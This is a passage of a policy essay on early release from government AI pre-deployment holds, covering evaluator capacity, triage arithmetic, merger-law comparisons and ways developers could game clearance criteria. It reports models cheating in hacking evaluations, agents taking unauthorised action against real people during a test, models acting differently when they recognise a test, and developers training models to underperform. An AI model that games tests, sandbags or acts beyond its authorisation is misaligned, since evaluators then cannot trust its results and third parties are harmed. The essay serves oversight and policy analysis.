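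Developers release models faster than this. OpenAI alone released at least eight between July and November 2026, counting each size separately. Two of them, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, came out on the same day as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). CAISI also has more developers to deal with, because it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May (AI Law Wiki, 2026, *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026*).

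### How long a review takes, and what slows it down

The best public guide to timing is the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024. It describes a pilot with three levels of testing:

- **Light tests** are automated and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- **Standard tests** add manual work to bring out the model's abilities, along with some attacks by experts, and take one to two weeks.
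- **Elevated tests** add full expert attacks and sometimes trials with human participants, and can take several weeks.

A worrying or surprising result at one level triggers the next, so the levels work as a form of triage. AISI called them a work in progress and said it was an open question how far the results of light tests could substitute for those of heavier ones. A rule for early clearance needs an answer, because it would release models based on the light tests.

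The AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping* says that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, while faster releases leave less time to run them. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

Software can reduce some of this effort. *Optimal stopping* introduces a program that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, including ones for mathematics and writing, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97%. The reduction would probably be smaller for early clearance, which depends on ruling out even low success rates, because the program requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. It does so because a single rare success may be what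 the evaluators are looking for.

Triage also saves computing power, though that isn't the main shortage. Computing makes up only about 7% of IFP's budget for CAISI. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) likewise argues that the scarce resources are experts, whom industry can pay more, and classified computing environments.

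Experts have to read what the model did as well as record its score. IFP describes evaluators reading through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it failed because a question was flawed. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, so a person has to check the successes too.

Some of these experts also need security clearances. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, but the benchmark that defines a covered frontier model is classified. Khan points out that the government has no workable way to get classified material from other agencies to CAISI's staff. An agency could therefore have enough evaluators but too few who are allowed to run a particular test.

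The computers also have to be secure because AI agents can act outside the test. In a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, agents at AISI took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since tightened its test environment and says that work remains. An agency therefore can't safely handle a rush of submissions by running dangerous tests on whatever machines are free.

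Evaluators need time with the version that the developer will release. AISI prepares its tests and drafts its reports before a model arrives, which moves some of the work outside the hold. It has also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the final one. This would help, but nobody has settled how similar the proxy must be. Mythos Preview improved a lot after its early checkpoint, so evaluators would still have to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

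### Testing in Washington before London

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that a senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

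The request is reasonable in that every additional tester is another place from which someone could steal an unreleased model. But it makes the larger institute wait for the smaller one. If each needs five weeks, testing in turn takes ten weeks instead of five, and ten weeks is longer than any hold proposed so far. And if American officials cleared a model early and the developer released it at once, AISI could not test it before release.

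The public would then lose a useful second opinion. Transformer notes that the developers' safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have shared its findings privately, but AISI's work clearly mattered. The two bodies can also share the work, as they did in July when they jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

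### When triage saves time

Suppose an agency has four teams that each work 250 days a year, which gives it 1,000 team-days. Developers submit 60 models that year, and a full review takes one team 25 days. Reviewing every model would take 1,500 team-days, so the agency could review only 40 of them. If holds expire automatically, the other 20 would come out unexamined.

Now suppose the agency first spends two days on triage for each model and clears 60% of them. Triage takes 120 days and the remaining 24 full reviews take 600, for a total of 720. In general, for N models,

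total team-days = N × [t + (1 − c) × r]

where t is the length of triage in days, c is the share of models it clears and r is the length of a full review.

| Triage per model | Share cleared | Team-days needed | Within 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,500 | No |
| 2 days | 60% | 720 | Yes |
| 2 days | 30% | 1,170 | No |
| 2 days | 8% | 1,500 | No |
| 5 days | 60% | 900 | Yes |
| 10 days | 60% | 1,200 | No |
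| 15 days | 60% | 1,500 | No |

Triage saves time only if the share of models cleared is greater than triage time divided by full evaluation time. With two-day triage, the agency has to clear more than 8% of models to save any time, and at least 42% to fit the work into 1,000 days. The length of triage matters as much as the share cleared. AISI's light tests took one to two weeks from start to finish, or five to ten working days. If the agency clears 60% of models, the work fits into 1,000 days with five-day triage but not with ten-day triage.

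The agency can save more time by making triage the first part of a full review, so that nobody repeats work. A model that fails a ten-day triage then needs only 15 more days, and the total falls from 1,200 days to 960. This design saves time whenever triage clears at least one model.

The share of models that triage can clear depends on which models the hold covers. Clearing 60% might be realistic under a law that covered every model from a large developer, but probably not under the narrower American framework. If triage cleared only three of the 60 models and the full reviews couldn't reuse its results, the total would be 1,545 team-days, more than with no triage.

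When triage works, the agency should put some of the saved time into the models it doesn't clear. In the 720-day case, the four teams have 880 days left after triage, or almost 37 days for each of the 24 remaining models. Without triage, each model would get less than 17 days if the teams divided their time equally. The teams could also use some of the saved time to audit cleared models at random. These benefits don't make up for poor triage, since a false clearance can easily do more harm than the evaluators' time is worth.

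Hiring two more teams would also solve the problem, since it would raise capacity to 1,500 days, enough to review everything. With five people each, the two teams would together cost about $3.5 million a year at IFP's rate, a small fraction of the $50 million cost of a single 20-day delay in the earlier example. Triage is useful mainly because qualified evaluators are harder to find than funding.

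An agency with plenty of spare capacity over the year could still miss deadlines in a busy month. A 25-day review takes five working weeks, so one team can't finish it within a 30-day hold, and teams would have to share the work. Models also arrive in bunches. If six came in the same week, full reviews would need 150 team-days, but four teams have only about 84 in a 30-day hold. With two-day triage, the teams could finish on time if two of the six models needed a full review (62 team-days) but not if three did (87 team-days). If each model independently has a 40% chance of needing a full review, three or more of the six will need one about 46% of the time.

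### What merger review shows

American merger law has used a hold with early clearance for decades. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days before completing it. The agencies can grant "early termination" of the wait if a deal raises no competitive concerns. To investigate in depth, they send a "second request" for information, which extends the wait. If they do nothing, the wait expires and the companies can go ahead.

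In the 2024 fiscal year, the agencies investigated about 9% of deals and looked closely at 3%. They assigned 184 deals to one agency or the other for investigation and sent 59 second requests, according to Mondaq's *HSR in Transition*. The total of 1,973 deals comes from American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026). The next year the agencies sent 41 second requests, and the share of deals that received one fell to 2.1%, according to Brown's *Deal values up, second requests down in fiscal year 2025* (2026). If AI evaluators could sort models that well, the agency in the example would need only about 170 team-days for triage and two full reviews.

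Early termination has been less dependable. The agencies suspended it in February 2021, citing a surge in filings and the change of administration. They called the suspension temporary, but it lasted four years. *HSR in Transition* counts the suspension among the Biden administration's policy priorities, so workload may not have been the only reason.

Early termination mostly saves the companies' time, which may explain why busy agencies give it up. The agencies have to sort the deals within 30 days anyway, and they save effort by not investigating most of them. Telling a company the result on day 10 only makes them sort its deal sooner. Similarly, the AI agency in the example would still need 720 team-days if it made the 36 low-risk models wait out the full hold. An overloaded agency could therefore keep triage and stop granting early clearance. A legislature that wants developers to benefit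 would have to require an answer by a fixed day, which would add pressure when the agency is busiest.

Early termination returned in February 2025, and the agencies granted 29% of the requests in that fiscal year. The year had begun the previous October, so the rate after the return was probably higher, perhaps around 45% if requests came in evenly. The agencies still refused many more requests than there were deals they thought worth investigating in depth. A refusal is apparently weak evidence that a deal is harmful, so the public shouldn't treat a model as dangerous just because it failed to get early clearance.

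The comparison with AI has limits. Merger officials can often tell from the paperwork that two companies don't compete, but officials can't determine a model's abilities from a form. Merger officials also had 2,006 transactions reported to the FTC in the 2025 fiscal year to learn from. Most large mergers are harmless, whereas the American AI framework starts with models that already look risky. If officials let a bad merger through, they can still challenge it in court. That remedy is slow, but there is no equivalent once a model's weights are published.

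### When reviewers run out of time

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. If it missed its deadline because it lacked people, hardware or bandwidth, the developer could deploy the model "without penalty".

Khan objects that review then "binds least when capacity is thinnest". In the example without triage, the 20 models the agency never reached would be released anyway, and they would not necessarily be the safest 20. The American hold and Warner's July bill have the same weakness, because neither lets officials extend the period.

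OpenAI's proposal has some merit. It would start the requirement only once CAISI has the necessary expertise and capacity, and it asks Congress to fund the center properly. A firm deadline also keeps officials from blocking a model by never finishing their review. Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from blocking a company's release is a legitimate aim. But an agency that has enough staff when the law takes effect may be short-staffed in a busy month or after a budget cut.

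Khan suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission. This is a good remedy for bunching. When three of the six models in the example need a full review, the agency is short by only three team-days, which four teams can make up in one more day. An extension works poorly when the shortage is permanent, because an agency that needs 1,500 team-days a year and has 1,000 falls 500 further behind each year. After one year, its four teams would need another six months to catch up. Developers would then be right to see an extension as an indefinite hold.

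An AI agency could borrow a compromise from merger law, where agencies extend the wait only for deals they have decided to examine. It could triage every model in the first few days, then extend the hold once, with written reasons, for any model it had flagged. The others would come out by the deadline at the latest, so the models released by default would be the less worrying ones, which answers much of Khan's objection. This would also be practical under pressure, because triage for six models takes only 12 team-days.

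Fees could pay for more evaluators. At IFP's rate, staffing a 25-day review with a team of five costs about $175,000, which is little for a company that loses millions while it waits. Sixty such fees would bring in $10.5 million, slightly more than CAISI's annual allocation. Merging companies already pay a filing fee that rises with the size of the deal. The main objection is that an agency may come to depend on the companies it judges, so Congress should set the fee in law and require payment whatever the outcome. It should also reduce the fee for small developers.

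But fees can't produce experts quickly. Khan notes that the special hiring powers OpenAI recommends would speed up recruitment but not close the pay gap, and that most people with the right experience have worked for the developers. An agency that hires them needs rules to keep them away from decisions about their former employers.

Outside assessors could provide extra staff sooner, but developers usually choose and pay them. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators independently. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators despite questions about the science and the evaluators' independence.

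Khan doubts that the government needs a private industry of assessors. Such schemes make sense when officials have too much work, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government evaluators would also be easier to keep independent and would be closer to classified information. However, the workload depends more on the number of models than on the number of companies, and eight models in five months from OpenAI alone is already a lot. Khan accepts that a mix of government and private evaluators may be reasonable if the number of versions grows.

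Outside assessors also draw on the same small pool of experts as the agency. As companies hire auditors under September's voluntary accord, the government will find it harder to recruit evaluators. The agency would gain most by giving outsiders work that needs no security clearance and can be done before a model arrives, such as building tests and measuring how well existing models do on them. It could then keep its own staff for running the secret tests and deciding whether to end the hold.

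## How developers could game each criterion

In the running example, clearing a model 20 days early saves $50 million, most of which goes to the developer. A developer therefore has a reason to make its model look less risky than it is, and many ways of doing so are legal unless the clearance rule forbids them. No government has published criteria for early clearance, so nobody has had a chance to game them. The methods below are conjecture, except where a named case supports them.

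### Keeping the compute figure low

If a developer counts its own compute, it could meet a compute criterion by undercounting. It could leave out post-training, the computation used to generate training data, or the compute used for a larger model whose answers trained the smaller one. It could also make the model more capable after it is cleared. Suppose the clearance line is 10^25 FLOP and a developer reports 9 × 10^24. If the agency borrowed the European Commission's rule for modifications, which ignores anything up to a third of the original compute, the developer could then add 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The released model would be 19% over the line but would not be reviewed again.

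If a developer under-reports its training compute, the data centre's bills may reveal it, because someone still has to pay for the chips. At the speed in the Commission's example of an H100 training run, a reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 5.1 million chip-hours. If the data centre billed the project for 8 million, the developer would need to account for the other 2.9 million. There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed runs or experiments. The agency should ask for a record of every run that contributed to the final weights, check it against the bills, and check again if the developer does any further training.

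A cluster of models just below the line would be another warning sign, but with a few dozen models a year it would be hard to tell from chance. Merger research has much more data. In 2001, the United States raised the size at which companies generally had to report deals in advance from $15 million to $50 million. Reported deals fell from 4,926 in fiscal year 2000 to 1,187 in 2002, partly because a merger boom had ended. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report, before and after the change. Among the newly exempt deals, investigations fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply relative to the larger deals.

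Those companies did nothing illegal by making more of the mergers that officials had stopped monitoring, even though officials could still challenge an exempt merger if they heard about it. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) comes closer to showing companies aiming for a threshold. It studied drug companies that bought competing projects and shut them down. It estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were of this kind, and found that they were disproportionately common just below the reporting threshold. An AI agency that cleared every model under a compute threshold should expect developers to put more effort into models that fit under it.

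### Choosing a convenient reference

A developer that has to show its new model is no more capable than a released one has an incentive to make the released model score high. Suppose ten released models are equally good at hacking, with a true success rate of 30%, and each has a published score from its own set of 400 tasks. By luck alone, the best of the ten scores will average about 33.5%. A developer that picks the top-scoring model as its reference gains about 3.5 points on average, most of a 5-point margin, without making a false statement. It could gain more by giving the reference model better tools or a bigger budget than its own model.

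Both tricks depend on the developer running the comparison. They mostly disappear if the agency names the reference model before it receives the new model, and tests both itself under the same conditions.

Splitting a large advance into several small releases is harder to catch. Comparing each release with a fixed reference model limits how much small steps can add up to, whether or not the split is intentional. Developers also have honest reasons to release in steps, since small updates are easier to test and fix. A deliberate split would show up in the company's records, because the finished model would already exist when the developer submitted the first release.

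The agency could therefore require each submission to name the developer's strongest related model, released or not, and the date staff began using it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, calls the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees one of the most useful dates in METR's study of the company. A developer already using a much stronger model would have to explain why it was submitting a weaker one.

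### Scoring low on purpose

A test-based criterion gives developers a reason to want low scores on dangerous skills. A developer that ran its own tests could allow too few attempts or use poor tools, and the result would look the same as an honest failure to draw out the model's full abilities. It could also train the model to fail tasks like those in a published test, or submit a weaker version than the one it planned to release. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, which may distort scores even if the developer has done nothing wrong.

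When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in April 2025, it advertised a score earned by a different version. The score came from LMArena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the model ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta had entered an experimental version that its fine print described as "optimized for conversationality", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. LMArena later ranked the downloadable version 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

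LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, and it changed its policies. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions, and one of its executives denied manipulating the scores, as Neowin reported. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. The launch announcement, also reproduced by Willison, credited the score to an "experimental chat version".

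Meta therefore disclosed the difference, though not prominently, and whether it cheated depends on what a reasonable reader would have understood. A clearance rule can avoid that dispute by requiring the developer to submit the version it will release and to list every later change. Meta entered a version that did better than the released one, whereas a developer seeking early clearance would want to submit one that did worse.

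Volkswagen's diesel cars are a much clearer case of cheating. Their software used signals such as steering and speed to recognise a laboratory emissions test, and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, which showed that the instruments and the roads had not caused the Volkswagens' high readings.

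Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, more than a year after the study. By then, American regulators were refusing to certify its 2016 diesel models.

An AI agency could do the equivalent of driving a car on ordinary roads by testing the product customers use. Evaluators could buy access through an ordinary account and give the released model the same harmless tasks that the submitted version had done. A large difference in the results would suggest that the developer had changed the model, and the agency could then ask for the weights and test again. This check wouldn't measure dangerous abilities, because the product's safeguards would block many of the questions needed to test them.

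Held-back tests, whose tasks the developer has never seen, can expose a model trained to fail the published ones. Suppose a model solves 20% of 200 published tasks and 35% of 200 equally difficult held-back tasks. The 15-point gap is about 3.4 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A 5-point gap would be only about 1.2 times its standard error, and the agency could conclude very little from it. The two sets must be equally difficult, which the agency can check by running models it already knows on both.

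Officials can also check a model's test results against the developer's marketing, since companies advertise high scores to customers and investors. If a developer claims at launch that its model beats rivals at coding, but the model scores poorly on hacking, the low score deserves a closer look because the two skills overlap a lot. The developer may, however, have deliberately removed some dangerous knowledge, which could also explain the low score.

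### An estimate just below the threshold

A developer can also slant its results without stating anything false. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, the level at which the company's threshold for AI research could apply. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

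In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by mid-July. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models at that time was low, so the doubt was more about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold than about how dangerous its models were.

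Anthropic has accepted much of METR's wider assessment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. On 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland told a British House of Commons committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions about acceleration (White, 2026). White's letter doesn't address the wording of the August report.

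This is weak evidence that Anthropic was gaming its threshold. The company gave METR the private version, which made it possible to find the difference, and the estimate really was uncertain. METR's later estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. But the public version left out a doubt that mattered a great deal because the estimate was so close to the threshold. The agency should therefore ask for the full internal report, with its ranges, whenever an estimate is near a threshold.

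Outsiders can't yet do this checking for the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. White defended the redactions on commercial grounds, accepted that they made METR's work hard to verify, and declined to give the committee the unredacted report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

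Other reviews have relied even more on the developer. METR (2026) based its pre-release assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), another review of the August report, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its practices at the time would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

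These reviews are still useful, because an honest company can be wrong. METR agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk was low, but found that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that the finding about the model's capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, and that METR's research has shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. A government can use outside reviews to find weak arguments, but it needs its own access to catch deception.

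### Letting a rival go first

The marginal-risk criterion rewards developers for letting a competitor release first. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous hosted models. The first submits its model on 1 March, waits out a 30-day hold and releases it on 31 March. The second submits its model that day, argues that it adds no new risk, and gets clearance on 5 April, after only five days in the hold.

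The rule would penalise the company whose model gave evaluators the most to learn from, and two companies might both wait if each expected the other to release first. Waiting is legitimate, though, and a later release may do less harm. The agency can reduce the incentive to wait by counting a model as part of the baseline only after it has been public for some months, which would also give defenders time to adapt. Counting only substitutes that are likely to remain available would have a similar effect, since it would exclude most hosted models.

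Even if the baseline includes only open-weight models, a developer could game it by publishing the weights of a model with weak safeguards, or paying a partner to do so, and then citing that model as proof that its next one adds little risk. The agency should therefore exclude from the baseline any model from the developer, its subsidiaries or companies it funds. Those models still put the public at risk, but the developer shouldn't get a faster release for having added to that risk.

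Overstating the existing danger is easier. In the earlier hospital example, eight attacks succeed each year before the release and ten afterwards. If the developer persuades officials that ten already succeed, the model appears to add nothing. The developer could do this by describing laboratory demonstrations as routine criminal practice or by citing the highest available estimate. A developer contradicts itself if it tells customers that its model does things no other model can do while telling officials that criminals already have equivalent tools. The agency can protect itself better by relying on baselines it has prepared itself.

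### How large the penalty has to be

A developer that cares only about money will game a criterion if the gain exceeds the expected penalty. To deter it, the agency needs

d × F > G

where d is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and G is the gain from gaming. With a $50 million gain and a 10% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $500 million.

| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
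|---|---|
| 1% | $5 billion |
| 5% | $1 billion |
| 10% | $500 million |
| 25% | $200 million |
| 50% | $100 million |

Most existing fines were not designed to deter gaming and are far too small to do so. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, so one such fine would not deter a $50 million gain even if detection were certain. Warner's July bill sets a minimum of $100,000 a day, or $2 million over 20 days. The EU's AI Act allows larger fines on providers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, which would be enough to deter a $50 million gain if the chance of detection were above about 17%.

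The size of the penalty has to reflect the chance of proving the offence as well as the chance of detecting it. If the agency discovers 10% of gamed submissions but can prove intent in only half of those cases, it can penalize only 5% of them, and the penalty has to exceed $1 billion. Intent is particularly hard to prove when the only evidence is a low test score. It's much easier to prove that a developer misreported the number of tokens it trained on or submitted the wrong version. The largest penalties should therefore apply to false or missing facts, and a suspiciously low score should lead only to further testing.

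Huge penalties also affect honest developers. If 2% of honest submissions led to a mistaken $500 million penalty, applying for early clearance would cost an honest developer an expected $10 million, a fifth of what it saves. Some developers would wait out the hold instead, and small ones would have the most reason to, because a single mistaken penalty could bankrupt them. A small developer that does cheat may be unable to pay.

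The Volkswagen case shows that the threat of a large fine is not always enough to deter cheating. The company cheated even though American law already allowed penalties of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in the government's first accusation. It eventually paid the US government $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of much larger sums to compensate owners and fix the cars. The cheating went undetected for several years. The people responsible presumably thought nobody would catch them, in which case a larger maximum fine would have made little difference.

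### Raising the chance of detection

Full reviews of randomly chosen models after early clearance are probably the most useful tool, because developers can't predict which models the agency will choose. The agency in the previous section cleared 36 of 60 models a year and had 280 team-days left over, enough for 11 full reviews at 25 team-days each. Those reviews would cover about 31% of the cleared models. If a full review catches 80% of gamed submissions, the chance of detection is about 24%, and a penalty above roughly $205 million would be enough to deter gaming.

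The agency should choose the models by lottery and not announce the choice until the review begins. It should test the model customers are using, with the same access to weights and training records as in any other full review. These reviews would deter cheating long before there were enough of them to measure how often triage fails. With 11 reviews a year, even if all 11 found nothing wrong, the rate of bad clearances could still be as high as 24% at 95% confidence.

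For open-weight models, a review after release comes too late to undo the harm. The agency could instead hold a random tenth of those that pass triage for the full term and review them before anyone can download them. If an unnecessary hold costs $50 million, this adds an average of $5 million per model that passes, which seems reasonable when nobody can reverse the release.

Signed statements make cheating easier to punish once it is discovered. A senior employee would sign a statement that the submitted version is the one planned for release, that the compute record is complete, that nobody trained the model to fail the tests, and that the developer has disclosed its highest scores as well as its averages. Knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency is already a crime in the United States. The risk of prison also gives employees a reason to refuse to cheat when their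 company would gain from it. Two Volkswagen employees received American prison sentences.

METR already uses something similar. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its GPT-5 test results were not misleading. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist meant to confirm the assumptions behind METR's assessment. METR also asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Both checklists relied on the companies' honesty, and METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers. A government version would deter lying more because lying on it would be an offence, but an executive could still sign it in good faith without knowing what a research team had done.

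Employees are the people most likely to know that a developer has gamed a submission. If 20 employees know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the agency has an 18% chance of hearing about it. At 5% each, the chance is 64%. These figures are rough because people who work together share loyalties and fears, so their decisions aren't independent. At Volkswagen, engineers and managers kept the company's emissions cheating secret for years.

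Whistleblower protection would make it more likely that someone speaks up. Employees and contractors must be able to report directly to the agency despite any confidentiality agreement, and the law should protect them from dismissal even if they are mistaken, as long as they act in good faith. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report serious AI dangers. The government could also pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in successful cases above $1 million. On the same terms, a $500 million penalty would earn an informant at least $50 million, which might outweigh even a large holding of company stock.

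Losing access to early clearance could deter cheating even without a fine. A developer that submits four eligible models a year and saves $50 million on each through early clearance would lose $600 million over a three-year exclusion, ignoring discounting. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss is $60 million, more than the $50 million gained by cheating on one model. Volkswagen admitted to cheating on emissions tests when it couldn't sell its next year's models, which suggests that companies take such threats seriously.

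Excluding a developer from early clearance does little to deter gaming if its future models will be too capable to qualify anyway. It also makes the public wait for the developer's harmless models. The agency could add a look-back, in which one proven case of gaming leads to full reviews of all the developer's earlier clearances. A developer that had gamed ten submissions would then risk penalties for all ten each time it tried again.

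### Favouritism by officials

An official who can save a company $50 million without giving reasons can ask for favors in return. Vague criteria let officials clear a friendly company's model in a week, hold a critic's model for the full term, and give a technical-sounding explanation for both. Companies would also have a reason to spend money on lobbying that could have gone to testing.

Some of the conditions for this already exist in the United States. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that officials briefed only a handful of companies on the unpublished framework, and that companies working with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports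 that more than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest developers.

The Center for American Progress worries more about officials punishing developers. Since February, the administration has been in a legal fight with Anthropic over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk. That dispute is separate from the June export controls on Anthropic's models. The Center imagines officials blocking one company's model while allowing a model from a competitor in which the president's family has invested, or giving early access to the Republican Party's national committee but not the Democratic one. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. These scenarios are conjecture, and neither the Center nor the two news reports document officials using the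 timing of a clearance to reward or punish a developer.

Critics disagree about the remedy. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who objects to a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", and Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency in charge. The Center proposes mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional power to override decisions. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. These criteria would also matter for early clearance if partners got a model as soon as officials finished with it.

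Court review is too slow to help with a single model, since a 30-day hold would usually end before a judge ruled. A developer needs a quick appeal, perhaps decided within three working days by officials who didn't make the original decision. Courts could still deal with a pattern of abuse later, but only if the agency had recorded its reasons, the evidence it used and any contact with political appointees.

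Clearance rates alone would rarely prove favouritism. If officials cleared eight of one company's ten models but only four of another's ten, the gap could be due to chance. A fair process with equally risky models would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 17% of the time. The companies' models may also differ in risk. Comparing the written reasons for decisions on similar models would be more informative.

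Measures against gaming can make favouritism easier. If officials choose which secret tests to run, they can give a disfavoured company the hardest ones, and if they choose which models to review after clearance, they can keep choosing the same company's. The agency should pick both the tests and the models by lottery, using a method it has published in advance. Once it retires a set of secret tasks, it should publish the tasks and scores, unless the tasks are dangerous, so outsiders can check whether every developer faced the same test.

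## Combining the criteria, attaching conditions and withdrawing clearance

A developer would like any one of the four criteria to be enough for early clearance, while an agency worried about false clearances would prefer to require several. Requiring several is usually safer, but a second test can add almost no protection.

### One criterion or several

Suppose an agency has two tests that make their mistakes independently, each of which catches 80% of dangerous models and passes 90% of harmless ones. As in the running example, 50 of 1,000 submitted models are dangerous, and the agency can tolerate a dangerous share of 0.5% among the models it clears. If passing either test is enough, the agency clears 18 dangerous models, because a dangerous model stays in the hold only when both tests catch it. If a model has to pass both, the agency clears only two dangerous models.

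| Rule | Dangerous models cleared | Harmless models cleared | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | 10 | 855 | 1.16% |
| Pass either of two tests | 18 | 941 | 1.88% |
| Pass both, independent mistakes | 2 | 770 | 0.26% |
| Pass both, shared blind spot | 7.6 | 770 | 0.98% |
| Pass all three, shared blind spot | 7.5 | 693 | 1.07% |

The last two rows assume that 15% of dangerous models have an ability that none of the tests covers. Each test still catches 80% of dangerous models, but the second now stops only about two that the first missed, while delaying about 85 more harmless ones. The third stops almost none of the remaining dangerous models and slightly raises their share of the cleared group, because it removes harmless models from that group.

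The four criteria overlap. An agency will often use the same tasks to compare a model with a reference and to measure its distance from a danger threshold, so weak tools, or a model that underperforms on purpose, can distort both results. Assessments of marginal risk also use those scores. A compute figure can mislead for other reasons, chiefly distillation and efficient training, and a good test can catch either. Low compute and low scores together are therefore much better evidence of low risk than two sets of low scores.

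Requiring all four criteria would be too strict, though, because a small update to a large model can never meet the low-compute criterion, however harmless the update is. A workable rule needs more than one route to clearance, each requiring two kinds of evidence.

### From filing to decision

The developer's file should identify the exact version it will release and how: hosted or downloadable, with which tools, to which customers. It should also contain the compute record (including any larger model whose outputs went into training), the developer's strongest related model, a description of the safeguards, and the highest score on each dangerous skill. The agency then works from the cheapest check to the most expensive:

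1. Officials read the file on the first day. A missing item, or the developer's own finding of a dangerous ability with no reviewed reference model to compare it with, sends the model straight to full review.
2. The compute figure decides how much testing comes next. A model below the clearance line gets a short confirmatory test, and any other model gets the whole triage set.
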